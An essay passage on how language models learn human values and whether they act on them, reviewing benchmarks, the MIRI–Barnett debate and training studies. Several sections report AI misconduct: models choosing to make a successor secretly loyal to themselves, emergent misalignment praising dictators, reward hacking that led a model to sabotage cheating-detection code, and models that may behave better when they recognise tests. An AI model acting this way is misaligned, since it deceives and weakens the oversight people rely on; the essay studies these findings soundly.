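That suggests a reply to the theorem, which is that if people share these assumptions, their writing should often reflect them, and a language model could learn them from its corpus. For example, a writer might say of someone who ate the slice that "she couldn't resist," which implies a failure of willpower, or that "she forced down a second piece," which implies she was being polite.

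There is some evidence that models do learn such assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) accepts that choices alone often leave preferences unclear, because the options can differ in thousands of ways at once. But when asked to explain a choice in words, the language models it tested reliably gave reasonable explanations suited to the subject, which the paper attributes to pretraining. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses this ability. A language model proposes what someone choosing between restaurants might prefer, and it never proposes the absurd pairs, because no ordinary writer would. It then estimates what the person would do under each hypothesis, and the system updates the probability of each one as the person heads for one restaurant or another.

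Steiner's example of teaching an ancient Roman to sort things into categories helps explain why. The Roman already has the concept of a horse, so a few gestures and some broken Latin would convey it, even though a program that recognised horses might be very long. Conveying "potassium-40" would take a great many words, although it is physically much simpler. A corpus can likewise teach a machine concepts such as temptation, so that "she gave in to temptation" becomes a short description of what someone did.

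One reader of Armstrong's essay on assigning values pointed out that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this was enough to reject the idea that he wanted the opposite of whatever he did, and that a few more obvious constraints would rule out most other wrong accounts of what he wanted. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, but replied that a huge number of wrong reward functions would remain, and that nobody had written down the necessary assumptions in enough detail. Another participant warned that obvious constraints can be false. If people's actions were making the future worse than random actions would, a machine that assumed people are good at getting what they want would infer that they wanted the worse future.

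A language model doesn't need anyone to write the assumptions down, so it avoids much of the difficulty that Armstrong had in mind. This makes the reply fairly convincing for ordinary cases like the supper. But the theorem's main point still stands, because behaviour is not enough without assumptions from somewhere else. A model can learn from a corpus that people *would say* her willpower failed. To conclude that she really valued the diet, a developer has to decide that people are usually right about such matters, and no amount of text can settle that.

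The developer also has to decide whose verdicts to use when people disagree. One writer will say that the woman let herself down, and another that she was right to enjoy her evening. If Americans and Indians explain the same act differently, a model that leans towards American norms when nobody mentions a country may lean towards American explanations too. The verdicts also mainly cover situations people have already faced. Suppose a robot could give the woman a drug that removed her craving for cake. Her friends may agree about why she ate the slice but disagree about whether the drug would help her do what she wanted or change what she wanted.

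### When a value and a surface feature fit equally well

If models learn from text how people interpret choices, they should be able to tell from someone's past choices what mattered to her. The *Deep Value Benchmark* tested this directly, and models followed the user's values in only 30% of cases.

Ashkinaze and colleagues built their test from 11 values, such as honesty, fairness and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal or informal address. They first confirmed that people saw the features as matters of taste. A language model then wrote choices between two AI assistants, set in fields such as law, healthcare and shopping. In one series, a user looking for legal software always prefers an assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The test question swaps the update frequencies,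 so that the assistant that avoids harm gives few updates and the one that corrects errors gives many. The model being tested has to predict which assistant the user will choose.

All nine models did worse than guessing, with rates from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate varied somewhat by value, and models followed a preference for tradition 51% of the time. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

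Following the surface feature was less clearly a mistake. Suppose that at every supper the woman has chosen the host's homemade chocolate cake over a shop-bought lemon tart. One evening he bakes a lemon cake and buys a chocolate tart. If she had been choosing his baking to please him, she will take the lemon cake, but if she likes chocolate, she will take the tart. It would be reasonable to guess that she will take the chocolate tart.

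Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let V be the hypothesis that she follows a value, F the hypothesis that she follows a surface feature, and D her choices so far. Then

P(V | D) / P(F | D) = [P(V) / P(F)] × [P(D | V) / P(D | F)]

Her choices fit both hypotheses equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many suppers the observer has seen. The models behaved similarly, following the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with either 20 or 40. The benchmark therefore mainly measures what a model assumes about people before it sees any choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and that a perfect overlap between values and features is a worst case.

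Their follow-up experiment is stronger evidence that models are bad at working out people's values from their choices. The researchers told the models to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences. This settles which hypothesis to use, but the average rose only to 33%. GPT-4.1 improved from 24% to 30%, and the two Llama models hardly changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without that instruction lowered the average to 25%, possibly because the models kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. When the researchers named the value that a user preferred, however, models could apply it, and they predicted the user's choice correctly 95% of the time.

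The wording of the choices may explain some of this. The researchers told the language model that wrote them not to name the values, but didn't stop it from naming the surface features, so the features may have been easier to spot. In the example about legal software, one assistant was meant to represent correcting past errors. It "focuses on actively identifying and resolving any potential communication errors", which also sounds like a way of preventing harm, and that is what the user had wanted all along.

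The researchers also did not give people the models' task, which was to infer a value from a series of a user's choices and then predict what the user would choose after the surface features paired with the values were swapped. In one check, people who had been told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, slightly less often than the models did. In another, people were told which value and surface feature each option should contain, and they matched the descriptions to the options 98% of the time. They could have done that from the surface features alone. Both checks used the original pairings of values and features, from before the swap.

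Without that comparison, researchers can't conclude from a rate of 30% that models understand people's values less well than people do. They could give a few hundred people the same series of choices and the same final question, and tell half of them to go by underlying values. If people, like the models, followed the surface feature without that instruction but followed the value with it, the difference would be that the models fail to switch when instructed.

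## Does a model that knows human values act on them?

Suppose a household robot knows that the woman at supper values her diet, that cake tempts her, and that she will regret a second slice. If its developers trained it to keep plates full, it may still bring her one. Its knowledge would be equally useful for selling her cake and for helping her avoid it. Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI have long stressed this gap between knowing human values and acting on them, and since 2023 they have argued with others about whether language models have narrowed it.

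### Two old arguments about genies

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 parable by Yudkowsky, describes someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the owner shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has a regret button, and it steers away from futures in which anyone presses that button. A burning beam falls on the owner before he can reach it.

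A rule against explosions wouldn't be enough to keep her safe, because she might still fall from a window and break her neck. The owner cares about whether she lives, whether she is burned or terrified, and whether the family dog dies fetching help, and each of these would need its own rule. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measures the size of a morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, which he thinks is finite but large. A genie would be safe only if it shared all of its owner's standards, and then the owner wouldn't need to make a wish.

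The difficulty in this story is that nobody can write down everything the wish should include. The Pump understands nothing, so the story doesn't show whether an intelligent machine would understand what its owner wanted. In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never meant that a superintelligence would find human values hard to predict, only that a great deal of information would have to get into what it *wants*. He never claims in the essay that a powerful genie would fail to understand people, though the essay is easy to read as a parable about AI, and one reader called it implausible to deny that it was one.

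In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine which confused human happiness with a permanent drip of pleasure drugs would be too stupid to threaten anyone. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant, but he worried that programmers would have to give the first, weaker version its goals before it could understand what they meant. That version would then improve itself according to those goals. Once it understood what the programmers had meant, it would have no reason to pursue that instead, unless they had already made it care about their meaning. He also suspected that "do what we mean" might be as hard to program as the values themselves.

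Language models have changed that order. Pretraining gives a model much of its understanding of people before developers shape its behaviour, so they can use words that it already understands. Bensinger's other claim, that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, doesn't depend on the order.

### Barnett's argument

Ten years later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic. He accepted that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand human values, and had thought it would be hard to make one care about them.

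He places a further problem, however, between understanding human values and caring about them. MIRI called it value identification, the problem of obtaining a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine might understand human values perfectly and still not provide such a function, because it might lie or say nothing.

1. MIRI's writers said that such a function would be hard to obtain, mainly because human values are complex.
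2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and usually does what people mean even when they word a request badly.
3. Developers can therefore put outcomes to a model like GPT-4 and use its answers as the function, with about the reliability of an ordinary person's judgement.
4. One thing that MIRI expected to be hard has turned out easier, so the whole problem should look somewhat easier, even though nobody has shown how to make a powerful machine care.

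For the first step, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares, also of MIRI, about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and blamed the flood on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. He pointed separately to the objective and to the process that pursues it, and said that critical work remained on both. Barnett takes this as evidence that MIRI considered the objective itself hard to get right.

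The third step sets the standard at an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett defends this by pointing out that Yudkowsky's parable was about the judgements of the Pump's owner, not those of an ideal moral expert. On average judgements, the evidence since 2023 favours Barnett, because GPT-4.5 came closer to Americans' average view of everyday manners than individual Americans did. But in 60% of stories, GPT-5 misjudged whether people like Mary, who bought the mouldy crisps, had acted reasonably. Few developers would want a robot to rely on such judgements without checking them.

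A year later, Barnett conceded that he had worded the post carelessly, and he restated its main idea. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This is a bolder claim than the numbered argument because it requires a model to behave well, not just to answer questions about good outcomes well.

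### Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares reply

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because they have to get into the machine's preferences, and having more to put in makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. He considered getting them into the machine's predictions a different and much easier task. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might include them, but the lack of better bearings is not what prevents anyone from building one. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

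Another participant summarised the disagreement in terms of program length. Human values once seemed to need a very long description, but now a programmer could write a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Someone replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share all its information. That is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't explain why the machine would follow the advice or what would happen if the advice was wrong.

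There is also a question of which goals are simplest for a machine that already understands the world. Let W be everything the machine knows, V human values and G some other goal. If training favours simple goals, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances, then the odds of getting V instead of G are

2^(K(G | W) − K(V | W))

Suppose that, to a machine that knows nothing, V takes 1,000 bits to describe and G takes 980. After pretraining, they take 50 and 30. Human values are now far easier to specify, but so is G, by the same amount, and the odds of V over G are still about one in a million. One of the participants used this reasoning to argue that a better understanding of the world doesn't necessarily help. But nobody has measured these lengths for a real model, and developers also train on examples that favour V, so the choice doesn't depend entirely on simplicity. The argument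 is strongest where G would lead to the same behaviour as V throughout training.

Soares thought Barnett had picked the wrong test. A model may know what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, he wrote, but the hard part is finding a concept that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can. He recalled predicting to staff at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If he remembers correctly, GPT-4's answers did not surprise him or give him reason to change his mind.

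A calculation shows why harder searching matters. Suppose a model judges plans well, but gives top marks to one terrible plan in every 100,000 (an invented figure). If a machine considers n plans, the chance that at least one of them is a terrible plan with top marks is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

This chance is about one in 10,000 for a machine that considers ten plans, and more than 99.99% for one that considers a million. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so an ordinary test of its average accuracy would not reveal the difference. A model's average error on questions about buses and churches is therefore little evidence of whether its judgements would stay reliable in a search over a million plans. However, a household robot choosing between a few desserts is much closer to the first machine, and Barnett's argument works well for it.

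### Values as answers and values after reflection

One reader of the exchange concluded that Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would settle on after much more thought, including ideas nobody has had yet. A language model can report the answers people give now, but it would need to do original moral philosophy to work out what they would think after centuries of argument. The reader considered that far beyond GPT-4.

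Soares's comments fit this reading. He wrote that few people have a clear concept of what the distant future should be like, and that the facts about what they would want lie partly in how they reflect and change their minds. He thought developers could avoid this problem by having a machine do whatever careful people would eventually endorse. Relying on a language model's picture of people instead would be worse, because small errors in its picture of how they reason could grow into large differences in their conclusions.

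Barnett asked Soares for a task that people could do but models would still fail at by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, or removing everything his own intellectual community had written, and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected it would not think of directing them toward what people would want on reflection. He added that this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, since it mostly tests whether a model can have a new idea. The test would still help distinguish original moral thought from familiarity with what others have published.

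The two meanings don't explain the whole dispute, because MIRI also discussed values in Barnett's sense. Barnett quotes a MIRI-associated page on machines that perform limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients. Such a machine wouldn't need a complete account of what people would want after reflection, but according to the page, limiting the task might only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Language models can now help describe many such tasks, including which side effects would be unacceptable. To that extent, Barnett is right that part of the problem has become easier. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that this leaves open what a powerful machine would do with the description.

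Some participants thought that this second point assumed too much. One asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't have them. We can't tell from its behaviour alone, just as we can't tell from the woman's eating whether she wanted the cake. Another participant accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they do so robustly. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could build a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers. Researchers can test this, unlike what a model "really" wants.

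### A model's reading about machines

Researchers can also train similar models on different text and see whether they behave differently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI. The internet contains a lot of fiction and research in which machines deceive people or seize power. The researchers wondered whether a model that learns to expect this of AI systems would behave that way when someone addresses it as an AI.

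The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news stories, lectures and film plots, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's.

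The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI system's own. The artificial documents covered the same sort of situations as 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training, when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant.

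| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Very little | 31 | 22 |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The last two models had read the same text about people, so they had the same opportunity to learn any human values it teaches. Yet one chose badly more than five times as often as the other on the questions with matching documents. The drop from 40% to 6% on the other questions shows that the good examples taught more than the answers to particular questions.

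The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Adding them made only a small difference on the matching questions and none on the others. Removing discussion of AI helped much more, but it also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the loss of frightening stories may not explain all of the improvement. A model trained on almost no text about AI may simply give the answers it predicts a person would give.

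All four models received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time on the matching questions, while the model given good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up doing better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. If so, keeping misconduct out of the training text isn't necessarily the best way to prevent it.

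The post-training data dealt mostly with dangerous or abusive user requests, and much less with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A company whose safety training covered the tested situations might therefore find a smaller difference. Tice and colleagues also report that most of the benefit remained when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, and that the method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

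All these results come from small models choosing between two written options. Before post-training, a model's choice is closer to a prediction of what an AI assistant would do than to a decision, since nothing happens as a result. The prediction matters because developers build assistants from such models, and an assistant can come to behave as the model predicted.

### When post-training changes a model's answers

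Bensinger's worry about setting goals early makes it important to know when a model's apparent values form. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions about 11 topics, including abortion, climate change and immigration. One question was whether a country should stop immigration. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

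They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each of the three stances. If v(s) is the probability of stance s, the change during a stage of training is

M(s) = v(s) at the end − v(s) at the start

They also measured what share of the stage had passed by the time the probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

Most post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, its probability of staying neutral on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples of everyday tasks, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. Neither collection was designed to teach a view on immigration.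 The Llama model probably learned to stay neutral from GPT-3.5's answers, which tended to avoid taking sides.

The next step is usually preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one to the other. Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to a popular set of such pairs. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer.

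| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They conclude that this stage does little to change the values set by fine-tuning. That is true of DPO, but "little" seems to understate the effect of SimPO, whose rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the shift towards supporting immigration that Alpaca produced. They explain the smaller changes convincingly. In the standard data, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances, so the model could learn little about which stance people preferred. When the researchers created pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation could change a model's stances, and the three methods changed them in different ways.

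A model that learns to answer neutrally about immigration presumably still knows why people favour it. If so, a short period of imitation can change what a model expresses without changing much of what it knows. However, the study measured only the stances in written answers. A model that writes neutrally about immigration might still treat immigrants unfairly if a company used it to screen job applicants.

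### Narrow training and general misconduct

Pretraining alone seems to have been less dangerous than some people feared. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay, argues that a model trained only to predict text should remain a predictor rather than become an agent with its own goals, and that this has held as models have grown. Its author now rates the danger at 1% to 5%, down from 5% to 10%. The essay says the main problem of this kind that developers have met in practice is misaligned personas, in which a model takes on the character of someone who behaves badly.

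Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight selected questions that weren't about code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for dictators and plans to dominate people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

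The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers. Both models had learned to write the same bad code, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the person writing it. Someone who secretly gives a stranger dangerous code probably means harm, while a teacher who provides it on request doesn't. Training on the secretive examples seems to have made the model more like someone who means harm generally. This kind of misconduct depends on social knowledge, because a model that had never learned what sort of person deceives strangers would have had less to generalise from.

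In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that accompanied the effect, including one that was also strong when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. They largely reversed the effect by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. That is reassuring, but it also means a developer could undo good behaviour with a fairly small amount of bad data.

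In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in training closer to what companies use. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

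That remedy changed what the action meant while leaving the action and its reward the same. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually start lying to friends. So a model's understanding of people can make its training safer or more dangerous, depending on what it learns from that training about its own role. These studies show that a model's behavior can change a great deal while most of its knowledge about people stays in place, but none of them shows that a model has lasting values of the kind people have.

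### What a company's own tests can show

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the limits of what it is authorised to do. The model might have misjudged where the limits were, or it might have known and gone ahead. To tell these apart, testers could ask the model, in the same situations, whether each action is allowed. If it said no and took the action anyway, a lack of knowledge could not explain the failure. Even then, the model might have failed to use what it knew, like the models that knew Mary couldn't see the mould but didn't use that fact when predicting what she would do. The company can decide against releasing the model without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know in order to fix the problem.

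If the company instead rated the model's risk of misconduct as low, it would be judging its own product. It could reasonably take into account how people will use the model and what would stop it if it misbehaved, so a low rating doesn't have to mean that the model cares about anyone. A lower rating than a rival's also wouldn't show that the company's model had better values if each company had chosen its own tests and thresholds.

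Good test results also set a limited bound on rare misconduct. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

3/n

After 3,000 tests without misbehavior, the true rate of misbehavior could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test, though a model that understands people well may be unusually good at recognizing tests.

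## What can be added to internet text?

The host who brought out bread and cheese had learned about guests from more than reading. She had watched other people entertain, and friends had told her when she made mistakes. She could also see her guest's face, and could have asked whether her guest was hungry. Developers can give a model some version of each of these sources of information, and researchers have begun to measure how much they help.

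### Records of people at work

Companies hold a lot of text that never reaches the public internet, such as customer-support chats and notes of client meetings. It records what skilled people did, including things they might not mention if asked to explain their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could put that unstated knowledge into words.

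Cho and colleagues used 700 maths tutoring conversations, each ending with a mistake by a child in the first to fifth grade. A novice tutor had replied to each mistake, and an expert had later written a better reply. Earlier researchers had interviewed four experts and condensed their accounts into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking from these. A typical result had eight steps, the second of which was to acknowledge the student's effort.

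In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using different guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. On average, replies based on the steps from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' own account, and 0.28 points higher than replies based on steps GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations.

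The second experiment tested whether the guidance helped people. The researchers analysed replies from 456 people who had never tutored maths, each of whom responded to about five mistakes. The table shows how far their replies fell below the experts' replies to the same mistakes, averaged over usefulness and caring.

| Guidance the novices received | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
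| Steps GPT-4o wrote without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| Steps from the conversations, any number | −0.09 |

These results don't fully support the paper's title. The advantage of GPT-4o's steps over the experts' account was clearest in how caring the replies seemed, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The experts had listed encouragement as one of many options. GPT-4o put it near the top, and about 60% of the replies from novices who read its steps began with something like "Good try". In the first experiment, general tips from a college's tutoring website did about as well overall as GPT-4o's steps, though the steps produced more useful replies. So at least some of what the model extracted from the conversations was already on the internet.

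The scores may also miss much of what makes an expert good. The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than the replies GPT-4o wrote without guidance, some of which gave away the answer. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's better for caring (a correlation of 0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). No child received the new replies, so the study can't show whether the guidance would help children learn.

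Still, the model didn't need many conversations. Guidance based on one to three gave unstable results, but quality levelled off as more were added. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the conversations.

### Judgements from the people concerned

A record of good tutoring shows what the tutor did but not what the child thought of it. Developers can ask the people concerned for their judgements, but those people may disagree. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,079 Americans which of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, they saw in posts from the social network X. The values came from a system developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each person rated 30 posts, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others and did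 not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

For each post, the researchers measured how similarly two sets of ratings ranked the 19 values.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people's ratings | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people largely agreed about | 0.294 |
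| The same model, adjusted using 25 answers from the person | 0.334 |

Measuring agreement by correlation makes people seem to disagree more than they do. If two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that 17 other values are absent. Some of the disagreement is real, since it remained after everyone had completed a training exercise and passed a short test. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

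To choose the 25 questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value. They then looked for the pairs of post and value that best revealed how people's ratings differed. For example, someone who sees humility in a borderline post may be quick to see it in other posts. A separate program combined each person's 25 answers with the trained model's predictions.

Epstein and colleagues describe the result, 0.334, as a 66% improvement over the agreement between two people. Most of that improvement came from learning what people generally agree on. The personal answers raised the correlation by about 14%, from 0.294 to 0.334. That is still a good gain from 25 questions, considering how little hundreds of less relevant answers helped digital twins.

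The researchers tested the program on new posts, but only with people whose other ratings it had already trained on, so a newcomer might benefit less. Seeing a value in a post is also different from holding that value. A robot couldn't determine whether to offer the dieting woman cake just by learning which posts she associated with self-discipline.

### Judgements with their circumstances

People's judgements also depend on what is happening to them at the time. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman whose job is to compare a model's answers. She is shown two answers to a question about stress, one giving practical advice and the other sympathy. She is under acute stress herself, so she chooses sympathy. The developers record only her choice, and their model learns that people prefer sympathy to advice.

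Some invented figures show how much worse a model can do without information about each user's situation. Suppose that half of all users are under acute stress, and that 90% of those prefer sympathy, while 80% of the others prefer advice. Overall, 55% prefer sympathy, so a model that has only this total will offer sympathy to everyone and please 55% of them. If it also has information about who is under acute stress, it can offer those users sympathy and the rest advice, and please 85%.

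Arzberger and colleagues propose "situated annotation", in which people record their circumstances, values and reasons along with each judgement. Developers would collect this from paid annotators before release and from users afterwards, because nobody can foresee every situation in which people will use a model. The same value can also call for different actions in different settings. Someone who thinks fairness means protecting the worst-off might want a lender to avoid approving loans that people can't repay, but want a hospital to avoid missing illnesses. If developers recorded only that an action was fair, a model could easily apply that judgement in a setting where it doesn't fit.

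The authors propose this but don't test it. They accept that an almost unlimited number of circumstances could matter, so developers would have to choose which to record. Checking data quality would also be harder. A common method is to include questions with known answers, but a surprising answer about values may reflect an unusual situation rather than carelessness. People also find it hard to explain which values lie behind their choices, so the authors suggest borrowing methods from design and psychology, including games that draw out knowledge people don't normally state. Even if these methods worked, many people would reasonably hesitate to give a company a record of their moods, religion and family troubles.

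### Video and physical contact

A camera can record some of those circumstances without anyone describing them, such as who is standing close to whom, who looks away, and who has no plate. In *EgoToM* (2025), a test that uses first-person video, models with little other context did better with a few frames than with a few lines of narration. The paper attributes this to how much any narration leaves out.

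However, a model can train on an enormous amount of video without learning to judge social situations as people do. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. A language model working from one-sentence captions matched people's groupings more closely than any of the 14 vision models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, which had trained on about a million hours of video.

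Garcia and Isik then trained several models on the participants' judgements. A model represents each clip as a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists shows how different it considers the clips. If people thought clips A and B were alike and C was the odd one out, the model received a penalty of

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 0.2)

Suppose clip A shows a hug in a kitchen, B shows someone comforting a friend in a park, and C shows an argument in a kitchen. A model that gives too much weight to the setting might put A and B 0.6 apart but A and C only 0.5 apart, for a penalty of 0.3. Training reduces the penalty by moving A closer to B and further from C. A second part of the training matched the overall pattern of similarities among many clips.

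In one version of the model, V-JEPA 2.1, this training raised the explained share of variation in people's judgements from 5.8% to 16.5%. The captions explained 13.4%, and people's own inconsistency set a limit of about 21%. Training on similarities between captions instead gave only 12.3%, so the judgements of people who had watched the clips contained information that the captions lacked. The trained models also focused more on faces, gaze and bodies, and less on the surroundings.

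This is good evidence that video combined with human judgements improves a model's social perception. But the participants were mostly young Americans, and they judged which clips were alike, not whether anyone had behaved well. A model could learn that two clips show someone giving comfort without learning whether the comfort was welcome.

Longer scenes are harder for models. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test called MOMENTS with more than 2,300 questions about realistic social scenes. Video generally helped models, but they still had trouble using it well. The survey also describes a video model that did significantly better on one test of social understanding after further training on another, which involved finding the relevant frames.

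Video also has a reporting bias, since people film birthdays more often than ordinary breakfasts. It can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but a robot in the room could find out by acting. If it reached across a guest's plate and she leaned back, it would learn how she reacts to a robot of its size and speed, which videos of human waiters can't show. These experiments all used recordings, so they don't show how much physical interaction would add. A robot that learned this way would also make some of its mistakes on real people.

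### Asking instead of guessing

A robot can avoid some of those mistakes by asking first. Suppose a household robot is 70% sure that a woman wants her old magazines thrown out. Throwing them out is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. Assume for now that she answers correctly.

| What the robot does | If she wants them gone (70%) | If she doesn't (30%) | Expected value |
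|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them out | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Leaves them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then does as she says | 9 | −1 | 6 |

Asking is best. Decision theorists call its advantage the value of information, which is how much better the robot can expect to do with an answer than by making the best choice now. Here, that is 7 − 1 = 6, so the question is worth asking at any cost below 6. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language models, which ask the question whose value most exceeds its cost, or act if no question is worth asking.

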